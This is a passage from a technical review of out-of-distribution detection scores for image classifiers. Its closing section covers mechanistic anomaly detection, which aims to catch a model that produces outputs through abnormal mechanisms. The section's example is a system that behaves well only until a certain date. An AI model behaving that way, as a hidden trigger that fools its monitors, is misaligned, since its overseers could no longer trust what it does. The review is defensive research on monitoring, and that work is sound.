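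In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) alter the representation and measure the effect on the output. For each class, they add up the 20 directions with the largest average amounts and scale the sum to length 1, giving a vector $v$. They then add $\beta v$ to the final representation of an input predicted to belong to that class, where $\beta$ sets the size of the change. The score is the resulting rise in the class's logit, and a large rise suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

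Layer normalization makes this work. Let $u$ be the representation after subtracting its mean and scaling it to length 1, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of its entries before scaling, and let $w$ be the class's weight vector. If the entries of $v$ average zero, a small change gives

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\big[w^\top v - (u^\top v)(w^\top u)\big]$$

Suppose $w = 4v$. The bracket is 0.76 for a familiar input whose representation has a cosine of 0.9 with $v$, and 3.64 for an unfamiliar input with a cosine of 0.3. Adding the class's typical directions changes the output much less when they are already prominent.

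### Does readability cost accuracy?

The table compares each sparse score with the competing detector that had the highest AUROC in the same study. The rows use different test data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Mahalanobis++ rescales features to the same length before computing distances.

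| Test | Sparse score: AUROC, FPR95 | Best competitor: AUROC, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, proportions | 0.873, 41.0% | Mahalanobis++: 0.887, 39.5% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, cosine | 0.924, 26.4% | Mahalanobis: 0.894, 35.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, cosine | 0.896, 30.5% | ViM: 0.893, 29.3% |
| Retinal scans, logit change | 0.937, 24.8% | Mahalanobis: 0.902, 28.5% |
| Tissue slides, logit change | 0.953, 23.2% | NECO: 0.947, 23.8% |
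| Endoscopy, logit change | 0.796, 55.4% | Mahalanobis: 0.841, 40.7% |

In these results, sparse codes do not generally reduce accuracy, but their advantage is less consistent than the studies' headline results suggest. Oh and colleagues report the best average FPR95 for their method in their main comparison, but Mahalanobis++, which they tested separately, does better on both measures when averaged over the same five datasets. They also used the autoencoder size and $k$ that gave the lowest FPR95 on the benchmark, which favours their method. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ViM had a lower FPR95 than their score (40.2% compared with 45.4%).

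The cosine score's large lead on the vision transformer comes mostly from far OOD data such as handwritten digits and textures. On NINCO, a near OOD set, its AUROC was 0.873, against 0.872 for relative Mahalanobis distance. With the ResNet-50, the cosine score did worse than the maximum logit on SSB-hard, another near OOD set (0.643 against 0.725). Some of its gain also comes from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour detector improved when earlier layers were added.

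Chhetri and colleagues attribute their poor endoscopy result to a shortage of data. The endoscopy dataset had 2,400 training images, while the other two had more than 63,000 each. They tried to compensate by training the autoencoder on a much larger endoscopy collection, but results still varied noticeably with the number of directions and the size of the change. A user with little data therefore has good reason to compare a sparse score with an ordinary Mahalanobis score before adopting the sparse one.

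### Do the named features cause the score?

A sparse detector can be accurate even if people can't interpret its directions. Oh and colleagues did not identify what individual directions represent, so their explanations go no further than a class profile.

Karmacharya and colleagues named the directions by giving GPT-5.5 the 25 ID images that activated each one most and having it describe what the images had in common. A vision-language model then judged whether the most active concepts fitted each of 200 ID images and 200 images from each kind of shift. The concepts fitted ID images more often, and the gap was larger in later layers. But the names were based on ID images, so they should fit those images better anyway. The test also used only each layer's top three concepts for an image, while the vision transformer's codes had 128 or 384 active directions per layer, so the named concepts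 may explain little of the score. Karmacharya and colleagues caution against interpreting the differences between layers causally.

Chhetri and colleagues showed a clinician sets of endoscopy images that strongly activated the same direction. The clinician, who did not know how the images had been grouped, found shared features such as the opening of the pylorus and picked out OOD images that lacked them. These findings are better evidence that the directions have clinical meaning. However, the researchers had selected those OOD images because the network was confident and the relevant directions were nearly inactive, so the study does not show how often a missing clinical feature explains a high score.

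Computing their score involves changing the representation and measuring the effect on the logit, which is a real intervention. This shows what adding the combined vector does, but not that any named feature is responsible. The factor $1/\sigma$ could also explain a high score. If two representations point in the same direction but one has half the spread, the one with half the spread scores about twice as high, so an input with weak activations overall could look suspicious whatever its concepts. Random vectors of the same length, or vectors from other classes, would provide a control, but the reported comparisons include neither.

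A user who needs a causal explanation can run three checks on a set of flagged images:

1. Restore the named direction to its average amount for the predicted class, keep everything else fixed, and recompute the score. Record how often the image becomes acceptable.
2. Make changes of the same size along randomly chosen directions. The explanation gains support only if the named direction has a clearly larger effect.
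3. Blur the corresponding part in familiar images. The amount of the direction should fall and the score should become more suspicious, while blurring an equally large area elsewhere should have less effect.

The first two checks test whether the direction affects the score. The third tests whether its name describes what the network responds to.

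## Turn internal changes into a detection score

Most detectors reduce the change inside the network to a single number without identifying the features behind a decision. This number may measure the strength of the response, its pattern across features, its position relative to the training features, or its gradients. Each score relies on an assumption about the trained network, and users can check most of these assumptions on held-out data.

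### Strength of response

If unfamiliar inputs lose signal on their way through the layers, their feature vectors should be short. The simplest score is therefore the feature norm $\lVert h(x) \rVert$, with low values suspicious. Scores computed from the logits inherit this dependence, because

$$z_c = \lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert w_c \rVert \cos\theta_c + b_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $c$. Suppose a classifier without biases produces logits of 5, 2 and 1. Halving the length of the features halves the logits to 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The maximum logit falls to 2.5, the energy rises from −5.07 to −2.81, and the maximum softmax probability falls from 0.936 to 0.736. All three scores now look more suspicious, although the features still point in the same direction.

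The last layer is not always the best place to measure the norm. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 responded strongly to OOD images too, while the block before it separated them from ID images much better. For a block with $M$ channels, where $a_m(p)$ is the activation of channel $m$ at position $p$, their score is

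$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sqrt{\sum_p \max(a_m(p), 0)^2}$$

One way to choose a network block without OOD data is to cut each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the object but keeps much of its texture. The chosen block is the one with the largest average ratio of the original image's score to the shuffled image's score.

With the selected block, the ResNet-18's average FPR95 was 25.7%, compared with 29.7% for energy. When Yu and colleagues replaced the last block's norm with the selected block's norm and recomputed the energy, FPR95 fell to 17.6%. This is good evidence that the last block's norm was limiting the logit score.

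However, the norm also depends on how much detail an image contains. Early blocks respond to edges, so a detailed image can produce a large norm whatever it shows. With the norm as the score, the same ResNet-18 accepted only 7.1% of SVHN house numbers but 62.5% of Places365 scenes, whereas with energy it accepted 43.7% of the scenes. A shuffling ratio close to 1 in every block, or a norm that rises with the amount of detail in held-out ID images, suggests that the norm does not respond to objects.

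Maximum logit and energy remain useful baselines, but they no longer rank near the top. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets. Average FPR95 was 49.0% for the maximum logit, 53.0% for energy and 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The best method, a modified Mahalanobis distance, averaged 34.9%.

### Unusual activation patterns

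An unfamiliar input can produce a high logit by strongly activating only a few features. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the average activation was similar across features. On iNaturalist images it varied much more, and some features had very high averages. ReAct limits each feature to a maximum $c$ before computing the logits:

$$\tilde h_j(x) = \min(h_j(x), c)$$

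The user sets $c$ at a high percentile of the ID activations, often the 90th, and computes the energy from the clipped features. In the example below, every feature has a weight of 2 for the predicted class, there is no bias, and $c = 1$.

| Input | Features | Logit | Clipped features | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 7.6 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.8 |

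Before clipping, the unfamiliar input has the higher logit. It also has the longer feature vector (3.4 compared with 1.8), so the feature norm would also fail as a detection score. Clipping removes most of the unfamiliar input's logit but little of the familiar input's.

On the ResNet-50, clipping at the 90th percentile reduced average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. The result depends heavily on the threshold. FPR95 was 44.6% at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which is worse than no clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a user can avoid this loss by taking the label from the original features after the detector accepts the input.

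#### Does batch normalization cause the spikes?

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization causes the high activations, because it standardizes new inputs with the means and variances stored during training:

$$\text{BN}(a) = \gamma \, \frac{a - \mu_{train}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{train} + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training. If it averages 4 on unfamiliar images, standardization places that average 4 standard deviations above the training mean, and later layers receive values that were rare in training.

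To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with statistics from a batch of OOD images. The activations then looked like those of ID images, and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for ReAct. This supports the explanation for that network. A real detector cannot use the procedure because it requires a batch known to be OOD.

But batch normalization cannot be the only cause. Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in a network with weight normalization, which rescales weights without storing activation statistics. ReAct reduced that network's FPR95 from 50.3% to 26.8%.

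ReAct depends on clipping lowering the logits of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones, which doesn't always happen. Yu and colleagues found that ReAct raised the average FPR95 of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet from 53.5% to 98.9%. A user can check for this problem by measuring how much clipping changes the energy of held-out ID images and of shifted or known OOD images. If the energy of the ID images changes more, clipping is probably harmful.

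#### Prune, scale or replace the activations

ASH, which Djurisic and colleagues published in 2023, removes small activations. One version, ASH-S, also multiplies the remaining ones by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{h_j > P_p} h_j}$$

and $P_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the input's own activations. SCALE, introduced in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), uses the same factor but multiplies every activation by it and removes none. This keeps the order of the logits the same, apart from any effect of the biases, so the predicted label rarely changes.

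SCALE increases logits more for inputs whose activation is spread over many features. If the two largest features in the clipping example are those above the percentile, the familiar input has $r = 3.5/2.1 = 1.67$ and the unfamiliar one has $r = 3.8/3.6 = 1.06$. Multiplying by $e^r$ raises the familiar input's logit from 7.0 to 37.1 and the unfamiliar input's from 7.6 to 21.8.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tested the theory behind SCALE, which requires ID activations to have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than OOD activations. This condition failed in three of the four main OpenOOD setups, and in those three, pruning separated ID from OOD data better than scaling did over a broad range of percentiles.

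Negative activations cause a more basic problem. If all activations are positive, $r$ is at least 1. But with activations of 2, 1, −1 and −1.8, the total is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.07. Changing the last value to −2.2 makes $r$ negative, so the factor shrinks the features instead of amplifying them. Eight of ten leading ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana examined can have negative values in the last hidden layer, so users should check for them before trying ASH-S or SCALE.

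Their own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), avoids both the percentile and the assumption about signs. It has three steps:

1. Sort the features of each training input by size, and average the sorted lists to get a reference profile $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$.
2. For a new input, replace its largest feature with the largest value in the profile, its second largest with the second largest value, and so on.
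3. Compute the energy from the replaced features.

The table gives average FPR95 from Guglielmo and Masana. They used optimized settings for the competing activation-shaping methods, while RAS has no settings to tune.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 48.2% | 50.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| ReAct | 51.1% | 42.5% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
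| ASH-S | 77.5% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| SCALE | 71.8% | 34.0% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| RAS | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.3% | 55.2% |

ASH-S and SCALE still do best on the ResNet-50 but do worse than energy alone on CIFAR-10. RAS is the most consistent. It gives every input's feature vector the same set of values, so every vector has the same length, and the energy can differ between inputs only because different features are the strongest. The large improvement on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, therefore suggests that the original activation sizes were misleading there.

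RAS also loses information when the sizes matter. In the clipping example, it would give both inputs the same logit because all the weights are equal.

### Position relative to the training subspace

Subspace scores assume that familiar features occupy only some of the available directions, and *neural collapse* is one reason to expect this. When a classifier keeps training long after it has fitted its training labels, the features of each class tend to contract towards the class mean. The class means spread out at equal angles around their common centre, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with them. For $K$ classes, these means differ along only $K - 1$ directions, so a ten-class network with 512 features would have 503 directions in which familiar features hardly vary.

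Neural collapse describes the features of training inputs and does not guarantee that the features of unfamiliar inputs will be different. It also cannot fully occur in some networks. A thousand class means at equal angles would need 999 dimensions, but a ViT-B/16 has only 768 features.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) proves when a subspace score can work. If an input's representation lies partly outside the subspace that ID representations span, and the representation changes continuously with the input, then the input lies outside the region where ID inputs occur. If ID representations span every available direction, no representation can lie outside their subspace and the score detects nothing. In practice, users estimate the subspace from a finite sample, so the guarantee requires a representation to lie further outside it.

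#### Add the part outside the subspace

ViM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines a subspace score with energy. Let the columns of $P$ be the main directions of the training features:

$$V(x) = \alpha \, \lVert (I - PP^\top) h(x) \rVert + E(x)$$

The user finds $P$ by principal component analysis of the training features. For each new feature vector, the user measures the length of the part outside these principal directions, multiplies it by $\alpha$ to put it on the scale of the logits, and adds the energy. A high total suggests that the input is out of distribution. Suppose two inputs have features (3, 4, 0.2) and (3, 4, 2), the training features lie near the plane of the first two coordinates, and the logits use only those two. The energies are identical, but with $\alpha = 2$ the scaled length adds 0.4 to the first score and 4 to the second.

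ViM was still the strongest competitor outside the Mahalanobis family in Müller and Hein's comparison, with an average FPR95 of 41.9%, compared with 46.0% for NECO. But with a large SwinV2 transformer and NINCO images, ViM had an FPR95 of 55.3%, compared with 38.7% for energy alone and 32.3% for NECO. ViM may do worse here because the part of a feature vector outside the subspace shrinks along with the whole vector, so ViM can miss short vectors that point in unusual directions. NECO avoids this by dividing by the length of the whole vector.

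A user can check for this by plotting ViM's first term against the feature norm on held-out ID inputs. If the two rise together, the score partly measures that norm. If held-out ID inputs lie about as far outside the subspace as OOD inputs do, the subspace assumption has failed.

#### Remove the dominant direction

Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, look for structure within a single image instead of comparing it with the training features. They arrange a late feature map as a matrix $X$, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, and compute its singular value decomposition. They then remove the largest component:

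$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The rest of the network processes $X'$, and the energy of the resulting logits is the detection score. The method assumes that OOD images have a larger dominant singular value $s_1$ than in-distribution images, as Song and colleagues observed on ImageNet models.

For example, suppose one channel has an activation of 3 at both of two positions and another channel has an activation of zero at both. The matrix has only one component, so removing it leaves all zeros. If instead the first channel is active only at the first position, with a value of 3, and the second channel only at the second position, with a value of 2, removing the largest component leaves the 2.

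On a ResNetv2-101, RankFeat had an average FPR95 of 39.7%, compared with 57.7% for ReAct. Applying RankFeat to two blocks and averaging their logits lowered this to 36.8%. The methods it was compared with all dated from 2021 or earlier, so these results do not show how it compares with recent methods.

The explanation also seems incomplete. A detector that kept only the dominant component had an AUROC of 0.863, about the same as ReAct's 0.867. It should have done badly if that component only made OOD images look familiar, so the component's direction must also carry useful information.

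Removing the component changed most predicted labels for OOD images but few for ID images. RankFeat is a poor choice for a network if removing the component changes many labels on held-out ID images, or if $s_1$ is no larger on shifted images than on ID ones.

### Gradients

A gradient describes how an output or loss would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li introduced in 2021, measures the size of the gradient of a loss that compares the prediction with equal probabilities for all classes. For the last layer, the gradient with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c - 1/K)\,h(x)$. Adding up the absolute values of all its entries gives

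$$G(x) = \Big(\sum_j |h_j(x)|\Big)\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{K} \Big|p_c - \frac{1}{K}\Big|\Big)$$

A low GradNorm score suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The score is the strength of the features multiplied by a measure of confidence, so it can be computed without a backward pass and relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce weak features. For example, a familiar input with a total activation of 10 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 8. An unfamiliar input with a total activation of 20 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 scores 10, so it looks more familiar even though the classifier is less confident.

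Song and colleagues found that GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.867 on the ResNetv2-101 but only 0.296 on T2T-ViT-24, a vision transformer. On the transformer, it usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID images. Larger feature norms on OOD images would explain this, but Song and colleagues did not report them. A user can check for this by computing GradNorm's two factors separately.

#### Use the direction of the gradient

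GradPCA uses the gradient's direction and is much less dependent on its size. Let $f(x)$ be the sum of the logits and $g(x)$ its gradient with respect to some of the network's parameters. For two inputs, the *neural tangent kernel* is the inner product

$$\Theta(x, x') = g(x)^\top g(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step that raises the output on one input would also raise it on another. In many well-trained classifiers, the kernel is large for inputs from the same class and small for inputs from different classes, a pattern Seleznova and colleagues call alignment. The gradients of familiar inputs then cluster around one average gradient per class, so they lie close to a subspace with at most $K$ dimensions, where $K$ is the number of classes.

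The method has three steps:

1. Compute the average gradient of each class and the overall average $\bar g$.
2. Find the main directions along which the class averages differ, keeping enough to account for 99% of their variation. This requires decomposing only a $K \times K$ matrix, even if the network has millions of parameters.
3. For a new input, compute the share of its gradient's length that lies in this subspace, where $Q$ projects onto it:

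$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert Q(g(x) - \bar g) \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - \bar g \rVert}$$

If only a small share of the centred gradient's norm lies in the subspace, the input may be out-of-distribution. For example, if the subspace spans the first two of three coordinates, a centred gradient of (3, 4, 0) has a score of 1 and one of (3, 0, 4) has a score of 0.6.

GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across six combinations of model and training data. It ranked first on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with pretrained models (0.940 and 0.821) and second with models trained from scratch (0.860 and 0.902). Seleznova and colleagues conclude that methods based on regular structure in familiar data work better with pretrained features, while methods that look for abnormal outputs or activations work better without pretraining. This pattern is worth testing, but the models also differed in depth or architecture. The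 comparison included the ordinary Mahalanobis score but not Müller and Hein's improved version.

If held-out ID inputs have low scores, the gradients are not aligned well enough for GradPCA. Summing the logits can also make the gradients too small to give a reliable direction. Gradients that reach earlier layers pass through the sum of the class weight vectors, $\sum_c w_c$, which may be nearly zero, as in Dietterich and Guyer's network. Softmax training with cross-entropy does not change this sum, except that weight decay shrinks it. Seleznova and colleagues also describe a version that scores each logit separately, which avoids this problem but takes more computation.

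#### Use the gradient to choose what to remove

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses the gradient of the predicted class's logit to find the features that affect that logit most. It sets the most sensitive 5% to zero, estimates the new logits from the gradients without running the later layers again, and computes their energy. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 7.9%, compared with 15.1% for ASH and 26.5% for ReAct.

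The method assumes that a falsely high logit on an OOD input depends on a few sensitive features, while an ID input's logit has support from many others. It fails if removing the sensitive features lowers ID logits as much as OOD ones. At the last hidden layer, the gradient of $z_c$ is $w_c$, so the method would remove the same features from every input predicted to be in class $c$. The removed features can vary among these inputs only if the method uses an earlier layer.

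### Mahalanobis++ as a test of feature strength

The scores based on strength assume that unfamiliar inputs produce feature vectors with small norms. Müller and Hein found that in modern ImageNet models, natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often had *larger* feature norms than ImageNet images. Noise and other simple synthetic images tended to have smaller ones. This pattern appeared in models with and without pretraining.

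A different problem with the ordinary Mahalanobis score is that it tends to accept short feature vectors. Müller and Hein showed this with a SwinV2-B transformer by multiplying the features of OOD images from NINCO by a constant while leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected all of the OOD images when their features were doubled, and accepted all of them when the features were halved or shrunk to zero.

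This happens because the Gaussian model behind the score fits the features poorly. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length. For example, if vectors have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their lengths average about 31.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In SwinV2-B, feature vectors varied in length far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes. This variation inflates the estimated covariance, so even a vector near the origin can seem close to a class mean.

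Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the mean features are (4, 0) for cats and (0, 4) for dogs. Within each class, the features vary a lot in length but little in direction, with a variance of 7 along the direction of the class mean and 1 perpendicular to it. Averaging over the two classes gives a shared variance of 4 in each direction. After normalization, the means are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shared variance is about 0.02.

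| Input | Features | Norm | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cat, weak response | (2, 0.2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Familiar cat, strong response | (8, 1) | 8.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Unfamiliar, weak response | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 29.3 |
| Unfamiliar, strong response | (6, 6) | 8.5 | 10.0 | 29.3 |

With the ordinary score, any threshold that accepts both cats also accepts the weak unfamiliar input. The feature norm fails on the strong unfamiliar input because its vector is the longest. After normalization, both unfamiliar inputs have the same large distance because their vectors point in the same unusual direction.

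#### Gains by model

Normalization improved the Mahalanobis score for 41 of the 44 ImageNet models and reduced average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. The table shows seven models, all pretrained on data beyond the standard ImageNet classes. Variance mismatch measures how much the variance of individual classes differs from the shared variance, and 0 is a perfect fit. The names after ViT-B/16 refer to training methods.

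| Model | Variance mismatch, before → after | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 0.12 → 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

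The last row fits Müller and Hein's explanation. That model's feature norms already varied little, so normalization had nothing to correct and slightly worsened detection. But a better covariance fit does not explain all the gains. The miil model's mismatch fell by only 0.03, yet its FPR95 fell by 16.7 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. Removing the length of the new input's feature vector probably also helps.

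Normalization also fixed failures on very simple images. On 17 kinds of synthetic test images, the ordinary score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten kinds with SwinV2-B and on fourteen with a CLIP transformer. Mahalanobis++ stayed below 10% on all 17 kinds with both models. On CIFAR-100, normalization reduced the average FPR95 over eight models from 52.5% to 44.1%.

### Why norms shrink in some cases and grow in others

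These results limit the strength-of-response account but do not refute Kang and colleagues' finding that signals shrink in later layers, because the two studies examined different shifts. Kang and colleagues mostly degraded familiar images or changed their style, while NINCO contains clear photographs of new objects. Blur and noise can destroy the patterns that activate late features, but a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal may contain many of those patterns. This would also explain why the norms of synthetic images shrank in Müller and Hein's study.

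Training also affects feature norms. Müller and Hein point out that earlier reports of smaller OOD norms came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Longer features on training images continue to lower the cross-entropy loss after the network already classifies those images correctly, which may widen the gap in norms between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning can change the norms too. The augreg and augreg2 models started from the same pretrained weights, but fine-tuning with a different learning rate and image augmentation gave augreg2 a much wider spread of norms.

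The network's design also affects what a feature vector's norm means. A Swin transformer applies layer normalization at each image position and then averages the resulting vectors, so the length of the average depends partly on how similar their directions are. The average of two vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, but about 0.71 if they are perpendicular. A long feature vector in this model can therefore come from a uniform image as well as from a strong response.

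Before choosing a score, a user should plot feature norms for held-out ID inputs, natural images of new classes, and corrupted or synthetic images. If both OOD groups have clearly smaller norms than the ID inputs, a strength score is reasonable. If the new classes have larger norms than the ID inputs and the corrupted images have smaller ones, no single cutoff on the norm can detect both, and a normalized score is a better choice. Normalization discards any useful information in the norm, so a user who also expects blank or badly corrupted images can keep the norm as a separate check.

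## Test whether an output was produced in the usual way

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* tests whether a network produced its output in the usual way. It flags an input if the reasons that explain the network's normal behaviour do not explain its output on that input. An unusual detection score shows that something inside the network has changed, but the network may still have produced its output in the usual way.

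Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it represents internally. Their example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them. The predicted pictures can be identical in both cases, so a detector has to examine how the model produced them.

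### Unfamiliar inputs and unusual processing

An input can be unfamiliar even though the network processes it normally. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Xu gave the example of a network that has learned to add. If it receives larger numbers than it has ever seen and adds them with the same algorithm, nothing anomalous has happened. Similarly, a classifier that saw no snow in training may still label a dog in a snowstorm "dog" because of its fur and muzzle.

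In the reverse case, a dog on a lawn looks familiar, but the network recognizes it by the grass. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag this image and accept the one of the dog in the snow.

A detector that tests whether an output was produced in the usual way should also accept a fox that the network labels "dog" because of its fur and muzzle. Even a perfect detector of this kind could therefore do no better than chance at detecting new classes, so users who need to reject foxes need another detector.

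Whether an output was produced in the usual way also depends on which computation the user examines. The Alignment Research Center suggests testing methods on a program that draws shapes, followed by a network that detects squares. The network may detect a square because the program drew one, or because four separate lines happened to form one. The program and network together produce the output differently in these two cases, but the network alone may process both pictures in the same way.

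### Explain normal behaviour, then test the explanation

Let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the network's output, such as the "dog" logit, and let $D$ be a reference set on which the network behaves normally. For a new input $x^*$, the detector estimates how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain why $f$ varies on $D$.

This requires a formal notion of explanation that is weaker than proof, since nobody expects to prove much about a large network. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a candidate. A *heuristic estimator* $\mathbb{G}$ takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and an argument $\pi$ about it, and returns a best guess $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi)$ of the value of $Y$.

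For example, let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate of $Y$ is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

The estimator should treat parts of an expression as independent until an argument shows a connection between them. It should also respect proofs, so an argument that proves $Y \ge 0$ must not lead to a negative estimate. Christiano and colleagues add that it should be unable to predict its own errors:

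$$\mathbb{G}\big(Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi) \mid \pi\big) = 0$$

For a classifier, $Y$ could be the average or variance of the "dog" logit over the reference set. A good explanation $\pi$ would describe mechanisms in the weights that let the estimator predict $Y$. The detector would check whether the same mechanisms also predict the logit on the new input.

#### Allow for bad reasons in the reference set

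A reference set may contain a few outputs that the network reached in the wrong way, so a complete explanation would include the bad mechanisms too. Christiano proposes choosing a number $\epsilon$ larger than the share of normal behaviour that bad mechanisms could account for. Any group of mechanisms that explains at least $1-\epsilon$ of the behaviour on the reference set could then be the complete set of good ones. For a new input, the detector finds whichever of these groups explains the least of the output, and flags the input if that group explains very little.

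Suppose three mechanisms contribute to the output "dog" in these proportions:

| Mechanism | Reference set | Ordinary dog | Dog on a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and muzzle | 70% | 75% | 5% |
| Body shape | 29% | 25% | 5% |
| Grass | 1% | 0% | 90% |

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a group of mechanisms must explain at least 98% of the reference behaviour. The detector can leave out the grass mechanism but must keep the other two, which explain all of the output for the ordinary dog but only 10% of it for the dog on the lawn.

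The same rule can produce false alarms. If the network recognizes dogs by 100 equally common coat patterns, each pattern explains 1% of the reference behaviour, so the detector can leave out any one of them. A dog that the network recognizes by a single pattern then looks anomalous. A smaller $\epsilon$ would fix this but requires a cleaner reference set.

The rule also works only if explanations divide into separate mechanisms, like the terms of a sum. If a group of mechanisms could arbitrarily include or exclude individual inputs, then for any output, some acceptable group would explain it, and there would be no principled basis for clearing or flagging an input.

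#### New situations

Distribution shift causes a more serious kind of false alarm. Xu wants the detector to flag any internal check that always gave the same result in training and now gives a different one. This would catch a system that behaves well only until a certain date, but it would also flag a harmless system the first time its input contains the year 2024.

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set, this is tolerable. With a million reference inputs, Xu expects a false alarm rate on the order of one in a million. Under distribution shift, the false alarm rate has no such limit. A classifier trained only on daylight photographs might trigger an alarm on every night photograph, even if it recognizes the dogs correctly.

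Christiano sketched a remedy for the vault that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings from a shared cause, the diamond being safe. A thief who tampers with both has to fake each reading separately. The detector could therefore accept new causes as long as they act through the usual shared cause. A classifier with a single output has no second reading to compare.

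### What nobody has built yet

The formal version lacks three parts, the first of which is the estimator. Christiano and colleagues describe it as hypothetical, and it may be difficult to construct. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for the basic problem of estimating the expected product of jointly normal variables. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of search problems.

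The second is a way to find explanations of trained networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls this the likely bottleneck. The plan works only if explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and Christiano puts the chance of that below 50%.

The third is the anomaly test itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and work on it is mostly on the back burner.

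Researchers have made progress on simpler estimates. One algorithm uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a basic fully connected network, to estimate its average output on Gaussian inputs. It calculates each layer's mean, variance and higher-order statistics from those of the previous layer. On average over networks with random weights, it needs less computation to reach a given accuracy than running the network on sampled inputs. This result does not cover classifiers trained on photographs, because their weights are not random and their inputs are not Gaussian.

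### Functional attribution

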